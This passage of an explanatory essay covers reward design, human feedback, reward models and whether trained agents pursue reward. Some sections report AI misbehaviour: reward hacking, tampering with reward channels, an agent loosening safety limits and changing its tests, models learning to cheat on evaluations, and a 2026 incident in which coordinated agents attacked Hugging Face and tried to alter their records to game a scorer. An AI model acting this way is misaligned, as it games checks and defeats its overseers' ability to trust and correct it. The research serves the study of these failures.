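The lap earns 1 and ends where it began. Going straight to the house earns 0.5 for the first step and 1 in treats for the second, and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, going to the house returns 1.4 and walking laps forever returns about 2.38, so a literal learner never goes in. Replacing the scolding with a shock would stop this learner, but not a more farsighted one. With γ at 0.99, the laps would still return about 12.3 even with the shock, compared with 1.49 for the house.

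In the first experiment, each teacher responded to 24 separate steps, which covered every possible move. Of the 39 teachers, 36 gave feedback that made at least one loop profitable. For loops through the garden, the researchers relied on the teachers' own view of what a dog would like. They asked, for example, whether it would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing at all. Later experiments tested whether people stop doing this when they teach a single learner over time:

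| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 39 | 36 people made a loop profitable |
| The same, with only physical or only verbal responses | 80 | 71 people made a loop profitable |
| One dog, programmed to improve and then perform perfectly for two days | 37 | A six-step loop earned 0.67 on average |
| The same, with seven perfect days | 41 | The six-step loop earned 0.19, which could be chance |
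| Programs that learned from the feedback, shown as dogs in two runs and as a child in a third | 540 | People taught the whole task only to programs that read praise as a signal |

(The first and third experiments had already appeared in a 2015 conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, so the two papers together cover 737 people.)

The last experiment is the most informative, because the teachers could see their feedback having the wrong effect. Every type of program learned to stay on the path. Those that maximised reward then collected praise there without going into the house, and the teachers did not reduce their praise in response. In all three runs, programs that could plan ahead were harder to teach than ones that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops.

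The programs that treated praise as a signal considered every policy the teacher might want, 2,592 of them in one version, and weighted each by how well it explained the feedback. Suppose two directions are equally likely to be right, and a teacher praises the right one 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. The praised direction is 90% likely to be right after one instance of praise and about 99% likely after two. Further praise barely changes that probability, so the learner has no reason to go back for more.

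The evidence comes from virtual learners in one small grid. The net reward from the six-step loop also shrank as the dog kept performing well, so people eventually reduce their rewards. But they do it slowly, and the results leave little doubt that untrained teachers don't work out the total reward a literal learner could collect.

### Feedback that depends on progress

A teacher's response also depends on how well the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog over three runs. In the third run, the dog always took a detour that avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. What differed was its behaviour in the first two runs. These are the responses to the first step of the detour, on a scale from −50 to 50:

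| First two runs | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been behaving badly praised the same step that others punished, so no fixed function of the dog's position and movement fits these responses. A designer could add the dog's past behavior to the state, as with the cleaning robot's last cloth. But a learner that takes praise literally as reward might then misbehave for a while to earn praise for improving.

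MacGlashan and colleagues suggest interpreting the feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of about +4 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst route, but about −4 once the learner nearly always takes the best one. The advantage of the best route also falls towards 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less over time.

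The COACH algorithm uses the policy gradient update from REINFORCE, with the person's feedback in place of the reward. It never adds up future feedback, so it doesn't learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect more. The robot in the test chose an action every 33 milliseconds, but people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applies the feedback to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the ones before that.

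One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An older method, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one test, praise made TAMER forget a behaviour. The trainer gave many rewards in quick succession for staying near a ball, then rewarded moving towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed put and got a single reward. This was smaller than the earlier total, so the prediction for staying fell below the one for moving, and the robot drove off.

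The advantage explains why the response changed sign, but it doesn't fit all three results. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about 0, yet people punished it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the behaviour the trainer wants. That would explain the punishment, but not the praise for a dog that had previously done worse. People may compare what a dog does with both its usual behaviour and the behaviour they want.

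### Scores with no zero

Developers of language models usually ask people to choose between two answers to the same question, which is easier than giving each answer a number. They then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, to predict the choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters:

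| Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 102 | 101 | 73% |
| −5 | −6 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% |

Adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction, so people's choices cannot determine where zero is. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets zero by convention, requiring all the scores to add up to 0. Because people only compare answers to the same question, the constant can differ from one question to the next.

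A score of −5 is therefore not a punishment in any absolute sense. If both answers to a question are dangerous, the less dangerous one gets the higher score, and the comparison doesn't show that either is unacceptable. The arbitrary constant in the scores has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But if an agent collects a score at every step and can end the task, the constant can affect whether the agent gains by finishing.

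Where zero falls on the scale also matters if a developer blocks every answer that scores below some threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and that using scores this way requires a separate calibration step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the running average of the scores, but this only puts zero at the average answer, which may be a bad one. A developer who wants a meaningful zero could have people compare each answer with a fixed alternative, such as a polite refusal, and subtract the alternative's score.

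The formula also assumes that people's choices are consistent with each other. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores can match all three percentages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such inconsistencies are expected when raters pay different amounts of attention to different pairs.

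Choices made out of habit, such as picking familiar formats or short answers, can also fit the formula perfectly, and the choices alone don't reveal whether they reflect habit or considered judgement. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that votes from raters with different biases can show how those biases differ but not the average bias the raters share, because a change in the reward could produce the same votes.

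Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the case where raters' state while working shifts their choices in a consistent direction. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but half the ratings come from people whose state makes them 20 percentage points more likely to choose A. Raters then choose A 60% of the time overall, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores A about 0.41 higher than B. The paper argues that reward models probably absorb such shifts, but it doesn't measure how large the shifts are in practice.

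Some errors come from the training method. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that the standard method learns little from pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Pairs of reasoning answers often have similar representations, and a correction for the problem raised accuracy on them by more than 5% on average.

### Rubrics and model judges

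Developers can also write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the right dose and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and take away 10 for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. Developers use rubrics and model judges mainly for open-ended work, where no program can check the result and people would be too slow to mark every answer.

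Unlike comparisons, a rubric has a zero point. A blank answer scores 0, and an answer that meets all three of these criteria scores −2, so it is worse than no answer. If the penalty were 5, the same answer would score 3. A designer can check the size of this penalty in the same way they would check the size of a crash penalty.

The judge can make mistakes and have loopholes, like the language models that mark mathematics answers. Judges that compare two answers can favour one because of its position. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes a correction for this, and showing each pair in both orders is a simple way to check for it.

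*RewardVerse* (2026) examined six reward models for video and found that two gave mostly low scores, while two others gave many scores near the top of the scale. In a separate comparison, one scoring procedure rated videos 0.77 points higher than people did on average. A uniform error would not change the videos' ranking, but this error varied by criterion. The procedure greatly overrated pacing and consistency and slightly underrated rhythm, so training on its scores could favour videos that people like less. Developers therefore need to compare a judge's scores with human ratings on each criterion, because the overall average can hide these differences.

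### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also telling the agent what she wants, and she may leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Singh, Lewis and Barto had studied a designer who chooses the best reward for a limited learner, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* addresses the designer's own limits.

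In one example, Alice programs a robot with a reward for reaching a target quickly and preferring dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she doesn't consider lava. When the robot encounters lava, it follows the reward literally and goes straight across.

The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well in the places she had in mind. Let V be the amount of intended reward that the robot would earn there if it followed the written reward. Then

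P(written reward, given the intended one) ∝ e^(βV)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β describes how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose the robot can cross grass or take a dirt path worth 0 to Alice. Crossing the grass is worth +3 to her if she likes grass and −3 if she dislikes it, and both are equally likely at first. She can write a reward that sends the robot over the grass or one that sends it along the path, and she writes the second. With β at 1, she would do this with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%, if she dislikes grass, and about 5% if she likes it. The robot can therefore be about 95% sure that she dislikes grass.

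The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. The places Alice had in mind contained no lava, so any value for it would have led to the same behaviour there. Although the written reward gives lava a value of 0, the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as before.

The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the lava's reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the route across the lava takes 4 steps and the detour takes 8, and crossing the lava adds −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability. The lava adds 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses it, expecting a total of −4 rather than the detour's −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare routes by their worst case. The worst-case total is −24 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

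This kind of caution needs a zero point, because adding a constant to every route's value under just one of the possible rewards can change which route has the best worst case, though it doesn't change which has the best average. When the researchers set the value of one action to 0 under every possible reward, the robot chose that action unless another was better under all of them. Using the starting position as zero therefore makes the robot stay put when it is unsure. Of the several zero points the researchers compared, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

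In simulated grids, the method reduced how often the robot entered lava. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree: the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised, while a robot that took its reward literally could be misled by one of them. In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those numbers, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar terrain, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

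A robot that uses this method to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The inference requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in a large environment, and it works only if the possible rewards include something close to the intended one. The experiments used only rewards that were weighted sums of features, and no human designers took part. The model treats the designer's mistakes as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps both the weighted sums and the assumption that the designer chose well for the training environment.

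### The case for a literal reading

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue for a richer account in *Social is special*, but they acknowledge that a literal reading of a reward is simpler. A designer can calculate what a literal learner will prefer before training it, but if the learner interprets the reward, the designer also has to predict the interpretation.

People can also teach a literal learner if they know how it uses their feedback. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, one artificial teacher punished entering the garden or walking backwards and gave a large reward only at the house. This teacher succeeded with every type of program, including those that treat feedback as a signal. The failures with human teachers could therefore be a reason to train the teachers and keep the algorithm.

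Any interpretation needs a model of the person, and the model can be wrong. In the first dog experiment, 16 of the 39 teachers praised almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that takes praise to mean "this was the right step" would misread them. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under each of three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They prove that a modified version works for all three, but a person may give some other kind. In the grass example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the robot's confidence from 95% to about 57%, and nobody can work out the correct β from the written reward.

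But a literal reading also makes an assumption about the person, which is that whoever gave the rewards worked out which behaviour would earn the most in total. That is reasonable for an engineer who has done the calculations and tested the agent in the conditions where it will work. The experiments with programs that responded to feedback showed that it is a poor assumption for members of the public who praise a learner one step at a time. It is better to start by treating their rewards as a signal of what they want, and the developer can check the interpretation by showing them the learner's estimate before it acts. An engineer's reward also needs interpreting outside the conditions she has tested, at least enough for the agent to stop and ask about the lava. Relying on measured signals would avoid some of these problems, although people still have to choose what to measure. Neither reading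 deals with an agent that influences the people whose feedback it learns from.

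## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

A designer who calculates how much crash risk a penalty allows assumes that the agent will do whatever earns the most reward. Byrnes assumes the same when he imagines an agent strapping a step tracker to a paint shaker. The assumption is true by definition for the ideal agent in textbooks, but for a trained network we have to check it in situations where earning the most reward and doing the task require different actions.

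### Three meanings of "the agent maximises reward"

In the mathematics, reward defines success, so the best policy is the one with the highest return, whether or not any machine finds it.

The phrase can also describe training, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This is a claim about the learning procedure, and it holds for any procedure that works.

Calling reward an agent's objective can also mean that the trained agent seeks reward, choosing actions because it expects them to be rewarded. We can test this by looking at the agent's choices, without deciding whether it has desires.

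Suppose a sensor in the bin counts cans for the can-collecting robot, and the trained robot collects cans reliably. All three claims fit this behavior. Now suppose the robot sees someone switch the sensor off, or discovers that the sensor also counts cardboard discs. A robot that seeks reward would stop collecting cans in the first case and start collecting discs in the second, while one that has only learned to collect cans would carry on as before.

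### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people treat the claims about mathematics and training as if they established the claim about the agent. His test resembles the one with the discs. An agent counts as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

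Turner's argument starts from policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, where the reward scales a change in the network's weights but need not be an input to the network. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest pleasure.

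He also argues that a reward is a schedule for strengthening some behaviours over others, not a statement of how good an outcome is, so a designer should ask which behaviours it will strengthen in a particular learner. The thirst penalty that Singh, Lewis and Barto found supports this view, since it was useful without being part of the goal. But the designer still needs to compare returns, because they determine which behaviour training favours among those the agent has tried.

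Turner argues that training, which selects agents for high reward, need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people pursue that as their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If the goal square is the only red object in a maze, for example, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

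Turner argues that proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return don't settle whether a trained agent will pursue reward, because they require the agent to try everything, and no sensible agent does. If the proofs did settle it, the same reasoning would imply that a person's brain would force them to cross the world for cocaine they had never tried. He adds that a capable robot that cared about tidiness would avoid pressing its own reward button, because the presses would change what it cared about. This last claim is more speculative than the rest, since it assumes the robot already has stable aims and can foresee its own training.

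Turner has since narrowed the argument. In November 2022 he withdrew the general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and in 2023 he added that the essay is about policy gradient methods without a model of the environment. He had already allowed for exceptions in the original text. He accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as planning for the most reward, would pursue reward, and that trained agents may acquire a secondary interest in it. He also wrote that training on many different tasks could favour thinking about reward, because the tasks have reward in common, and that he had not yet analysed language models that start from pretraining. These exceptions cover much of what developers now build. Turner later called the essay his most important of that year, but said he expected the most influential systems to be language models with tools, not networks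 with aims of their own.

### When training would favour seeking reward

In the discussion under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour agents that choose actions this way over time. Jacob Cannell similarly argued that an agent that plans well enough to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and would normally pursue it.

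Byrnes took a position in between and would weaken Turner's claim from "will not" to "will not necessarily" try to maximise reward. He argued that completing the task and getting reward coincide early in training, so an agent could end up aiming at either or both. Lukas Finnveden replied that it matters how often the two differ. If they differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward, it may never learn the difference. But if people rate its answers, it can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the raters will like. Byrnes agreed that this favours reward-seeking, other things being equal, but said that other features of training could outweigh a small advantage.

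The policy gradient update shows how these points fit together. Suppose a model has two habits. Answering as well as it can earns 0.90 on average, and predicting what the rater will like earns 0.92. If it uses the second habit with probability p, the average change in that habit's score after one sampled answer is

p × (1 − p) × (0.92 − 0.90)

The change is 0.005 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00002, or 250 times smaller, at p = 0.001. It is zero if the two habits always receive the same reward, as Turner's maze example suggests, or if the model never thinks about the rater. If the model sometimes thinks about the rater and gets slightly more reward when it does, training strengthens that habit slowly at first and then faster, as Christiano expects.

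The calculation treats the habits as separate, but in a real network, training on one task can strengthen a habit in another. It is still useful for identifying what to look for, namely how often an agent considers its reward at all and how often doing so leads to more reward. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests and graders, so it starts with a higher p than a maze robot does.

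### When the observed reward is wrong

If an agent does seek reward, any fault in the reward is also a fault in its goal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a true reward, which the designer intends, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and it can differ from state to state.

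In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. The agent did not need any concept of reward to do this. In another example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

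Suppose the shower gives an observed reward of 1 per step and cleaning the kitchen gives 0.8. The robot can't tell which of these worlds it is in:

| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower sensor is faulty | True reward if the kitchen sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the robot spends k of 100 steps in the shower, its total true reward is 80 − 0.8k in the first world and 20 + 0.8k in the second. The two totals always add up to 100, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other. Cleaning all the time falls 80 short of the best possible total in the second world, and showering all the time falls 80 short in the first. The safest plan is to divide the time equally, which falls 40 short in both.

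Everitt and colleagues prove that if no form of reward corruption can be ruled out, every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst policy. More experience doesn't help, because two worlds with different true rewards can give the agent the same observations.

An agent that reasons about which rewards might be corrupt can still do almost as badly as possible, even if the designer knows that some states are safe, such as those in a laboratory where she has checked the sensors, and that only a few others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent information about a state from somewhere else. A robot that learns about the shower only from the sensor in the shower can't discover the fault, but it could learn from a story in which people have no use for a robot that stands in a shower.

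They also suggest having the agent choose at random among states with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states have an observed reward of 0.9 or more, and 5 of those are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. Picking one of the 100 at random and staying there gives a true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 per step on average. An agent that picks the highest observed reward may well pick a corrupt state, such as the shower. Random choice works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

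### Agents that interfere with their reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask what a planning agent would conclude about where its reward comes from. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent could suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Ordinary experience fits both equally well, so the agent has a reason to test them, for example by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

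The agent could gain far more reward from the test than it could lose. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If reward depends on the camera, the card earns 1 per step, a total gain of 400. If reward depends on the box, the agent loses at most 0.6 by wasting one step. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.15% chance that reward depends on the camera. Once the test succeeds, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from taking the card away.

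The argument depends on an agent that plans far ahead for reward, thinks of both explanations, has no strong bias towards the box and can run the test without giving up much reward. Turner would deny that policy gradient training produces such an agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe what would follow if some method did.

An agent that learns its reward function from people while it acts can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) analyses this problem. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its user wants tea or coffee, and both are equally likely. Serving tea to someone who wants it earns 10, and serving coffee to someone who wants it earns 6, because the coffee machine is slow. Serving the wrong drink earns nothing. If the robot asks and does as it is told, its expected reward is 8. If it can ask a leading question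 that always produces the answer "tea", with a penalty of 1 for doing so, its expected reward is 9 under the reward function it will then have learned.

The leading question is worse in both cases when scored by what the user wanted beforehand. The score is 9 instead of 10 for a tea drinker, and −1 instead of 6 for a coffee drinker. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can push the expected reward function in a chosen direction. The remedy is to make the reward depend on a fact that the agent can discover but not change, such as what the user wanted before the robot spoke. Such a fact is easier to define than to measure, since the robot usually has to find it out by asking.

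### A capable agent with a fixed proxy

An agent that drives a racing boat in circles does little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when the harm becomes catastrophic. In its model, a designer has a true reward for each possible outcome but can write down only a proxy reward, which stays fixed. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

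Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective is more dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that objective, with results that people would probably hate. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

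To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain enough information about the true reward. The theorem gives a minimum:

information needed ≥ D/a

For each outcome, there is some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these chances. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an agent achieves with an unrelated objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated objective gives 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is also one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits. D is divided by a because most safe outcomes the designer could describe will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to describe alternatives.

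But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, and even if a is one in a billion, the minimum is about 290 megabytes, which is not much for a modern developer. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But describing one future in full takes far more information than picking out some safe future, unless safe futures are extremely rare. The practical conclusion depends on how rare they are, which the theorem takes as given.

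The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's preferences have more structure than that, so a designer may need to specify less than the bound implies.

For example, the proxy reward for an agent working on an electricity grid might count outages and check whether the agent's code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could rule out either trick once she had thought of it, but she couldn't rule out every such trick in advance.

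Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimisation can be better than none. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that does better than the harmless baseline if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that baseline. A designer can't work out from the proof how close the agent must stay for the particular proxy she has. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continually updating the proxy while the agent works, as Silver and Sutton propose, but leave open whether this is safe.

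These results are about agents that maximise reward by definition. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with frozen weights, and that such a model does not explicitly optimise an objective. Whether it behaves as if it were optimising one is an empirical question.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The classic evidence that agents can learn to pursue something other than reward comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved it. The agents still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but they kept running to the right-hand end, often passing the coin, even though only collecting it had ever earned them a reward. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent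 keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

The reward was correct and ranked the coin above the wall. In the training levels, running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so training didn't favor either. The result supports the claim that training selects for whatever has earned reward, and counts against the claim that agents generally seek reward itself. It doesn't settle exactly what the agent had learned, because heading right, looking for the end wall and following the layout of the level would all have looked alike in many tests.

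We can't infer much from the CoinRun result about a language model that can describe its own training. The agent saw only the screen and had no way to represent a grader, so it couldn't have pursued one.

### Training that teaches cheating

Recent experiments show how easily training overrides a rule. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model, to follow written rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained the copies and the original model in coding environments where cheating could earn the reward. They measured the effect on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating.

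The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the rules also learned to cheat, and adding further rewards for following the rules did not reduce their cheating. They still cheated less often than the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases.

This is good evidence that training selects for rewarded behaviour even when earlier training taught against it. It is weaker evidence that the models sought reward, because a model that did so would presumably have used the loophole in the thank-you note too. The models may simply have learned ways to get past tests in code. The earlier training may also have had only a shallow effect, since on one set of coding tasks the models trained on the rules cheated about as often as the original model even before the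 second round of training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model seeks reward by changing what it believes will be rewarded and seeing whether its behaviour follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind done at Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the program that scores the model's work, gave higher scores to one behaviour, while the company's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the two behaviours were swapped. Both copies then did the same task, which didn't mention what the grader rewarded or what the leadership preferred.

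The beliefs were put into training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The main subjects were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise:

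| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. The large difference between the two copies therefore comes mostly from the one that became honest after reading that honesty would score well. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty.

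The researchers also set other authorities against one another, such as users and the company's leadership, to check whether the model would follow any instruction it had absorbed from documents, whoever was said to have given it. Over 14 coding evaluations, the model tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while the results for the other pairs stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so general suggestibility is an unlikely explanation. The model may instead have treated the grader's preference as the best evidence of what the task required. Even then, it would have been putting the grader first, because the documents said outright that the leadership wanted something else.

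Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model that Khursheed and colleagues used, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A model that learns to cheat on tests may therefore start trying, more generally, to satisfy whatever scores it.

These results are the best evidence so far that a trained agent can seek reward. They don't show that it values reward for its own sake, since a model could also follow its grader to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, which they treat as a matter of degree that varies with the type of task. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models get. Turner was right that reward-seeking does not follow from the mathematics, but the o3 run suggests that training can produce it in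 the kind of system his essay set aside.

### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 showed similar behaviour outside a designed experiment. OpenAI was running agents on a benchmark of computer-security tasks, each of which requires an agent to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

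The agents already had a way to work out the answers. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. They worked hard to get around this check and looked for ways to alter their own records. OpenAI had apparently never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

These agents worked towards the verdict they imagined, which fits the claim that agents seek reward, if an evaluation score counts as reward. Had they cared only about the answer, they would have submitted it, and had they cared about the task as its designers meant it, they would have reported that they were stuck. But an evaluation normally doesn't change a model's weights, so the agents were probably repeating a habit from training.

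Other explanations are possible. A fault in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. The agents also influenced one another. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group, which is hard to explain if each was trying to maximise its own score. The agents on the message board were also a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

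METR had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though it says they are often unreliable. The finding about motives is therefore a judgement based on the reasoning and messages of the agents it studied, without a controlled comparison like the one Højmark and colleagues made.

In a progress report published that June, METR (2026) had described a milder version of the same pattern. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power. An agent would behave this way if it wanted to look successful on its current task, or if it had learned never to hand in a failure.

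### Testing where reward and intention come apart

Normal operation can't reveal what an agent has learned, because the task, the cues that went with it and the reward all point the same way. The designer has to separate them. Suppose the can-collecting robot trained in an office where the cans were always in the kitchen:

| Test | A robot that learned to collect cans | A robot that learned to go to the kitchen | A robot that seeks reward |
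|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cans in the hall | Goes to the hall | Goes to the kitchen | Goes to the hall |
| Switch off the can counter while it watches | Keeps collecting | Still goes to the kitchen | Stops |
| Let it discover that discs also count | Ignores the discs | Ignores the discs | Collects discs |

The first test would have caught the CoinRun agent but does not detect reward-seeking. The other two do detect it, as long as the robot understands what has changed and doesn't recognise the test. A robot that expected a good score for ignoring the discs would ignore them.

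Designers can correct a wrong cue by varying the training. If the cans are sometimes in the hall, going to the kitchen earns less than looking for cans, so the policy gradient favors looking for cans. This may fail with an agent that seeks reward. In every situation the designer adds, doing what the scorer rewards still earns the most, so training has nothing to correct in an agent that predicts the scorer correctly. Højmark and colleagues make this point about language models. Better scoring will improve how such an agent behaves while somebody is scoring it, but it won't stop the agent from pursuing the score.

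It is easier to avoid rewarding cheating in the first place. The designer can look for loopholes before training, such as checkers that accept wrong answers, and keep the scorer out of the agent's reach. She can also remove impossible tasks or give partial credit for reporting them, which discourages cheating just as credit for "I don't know" discourages guessing. But she has to know which tasks are impossible, or the agent will get credit for giving up on hard ones.
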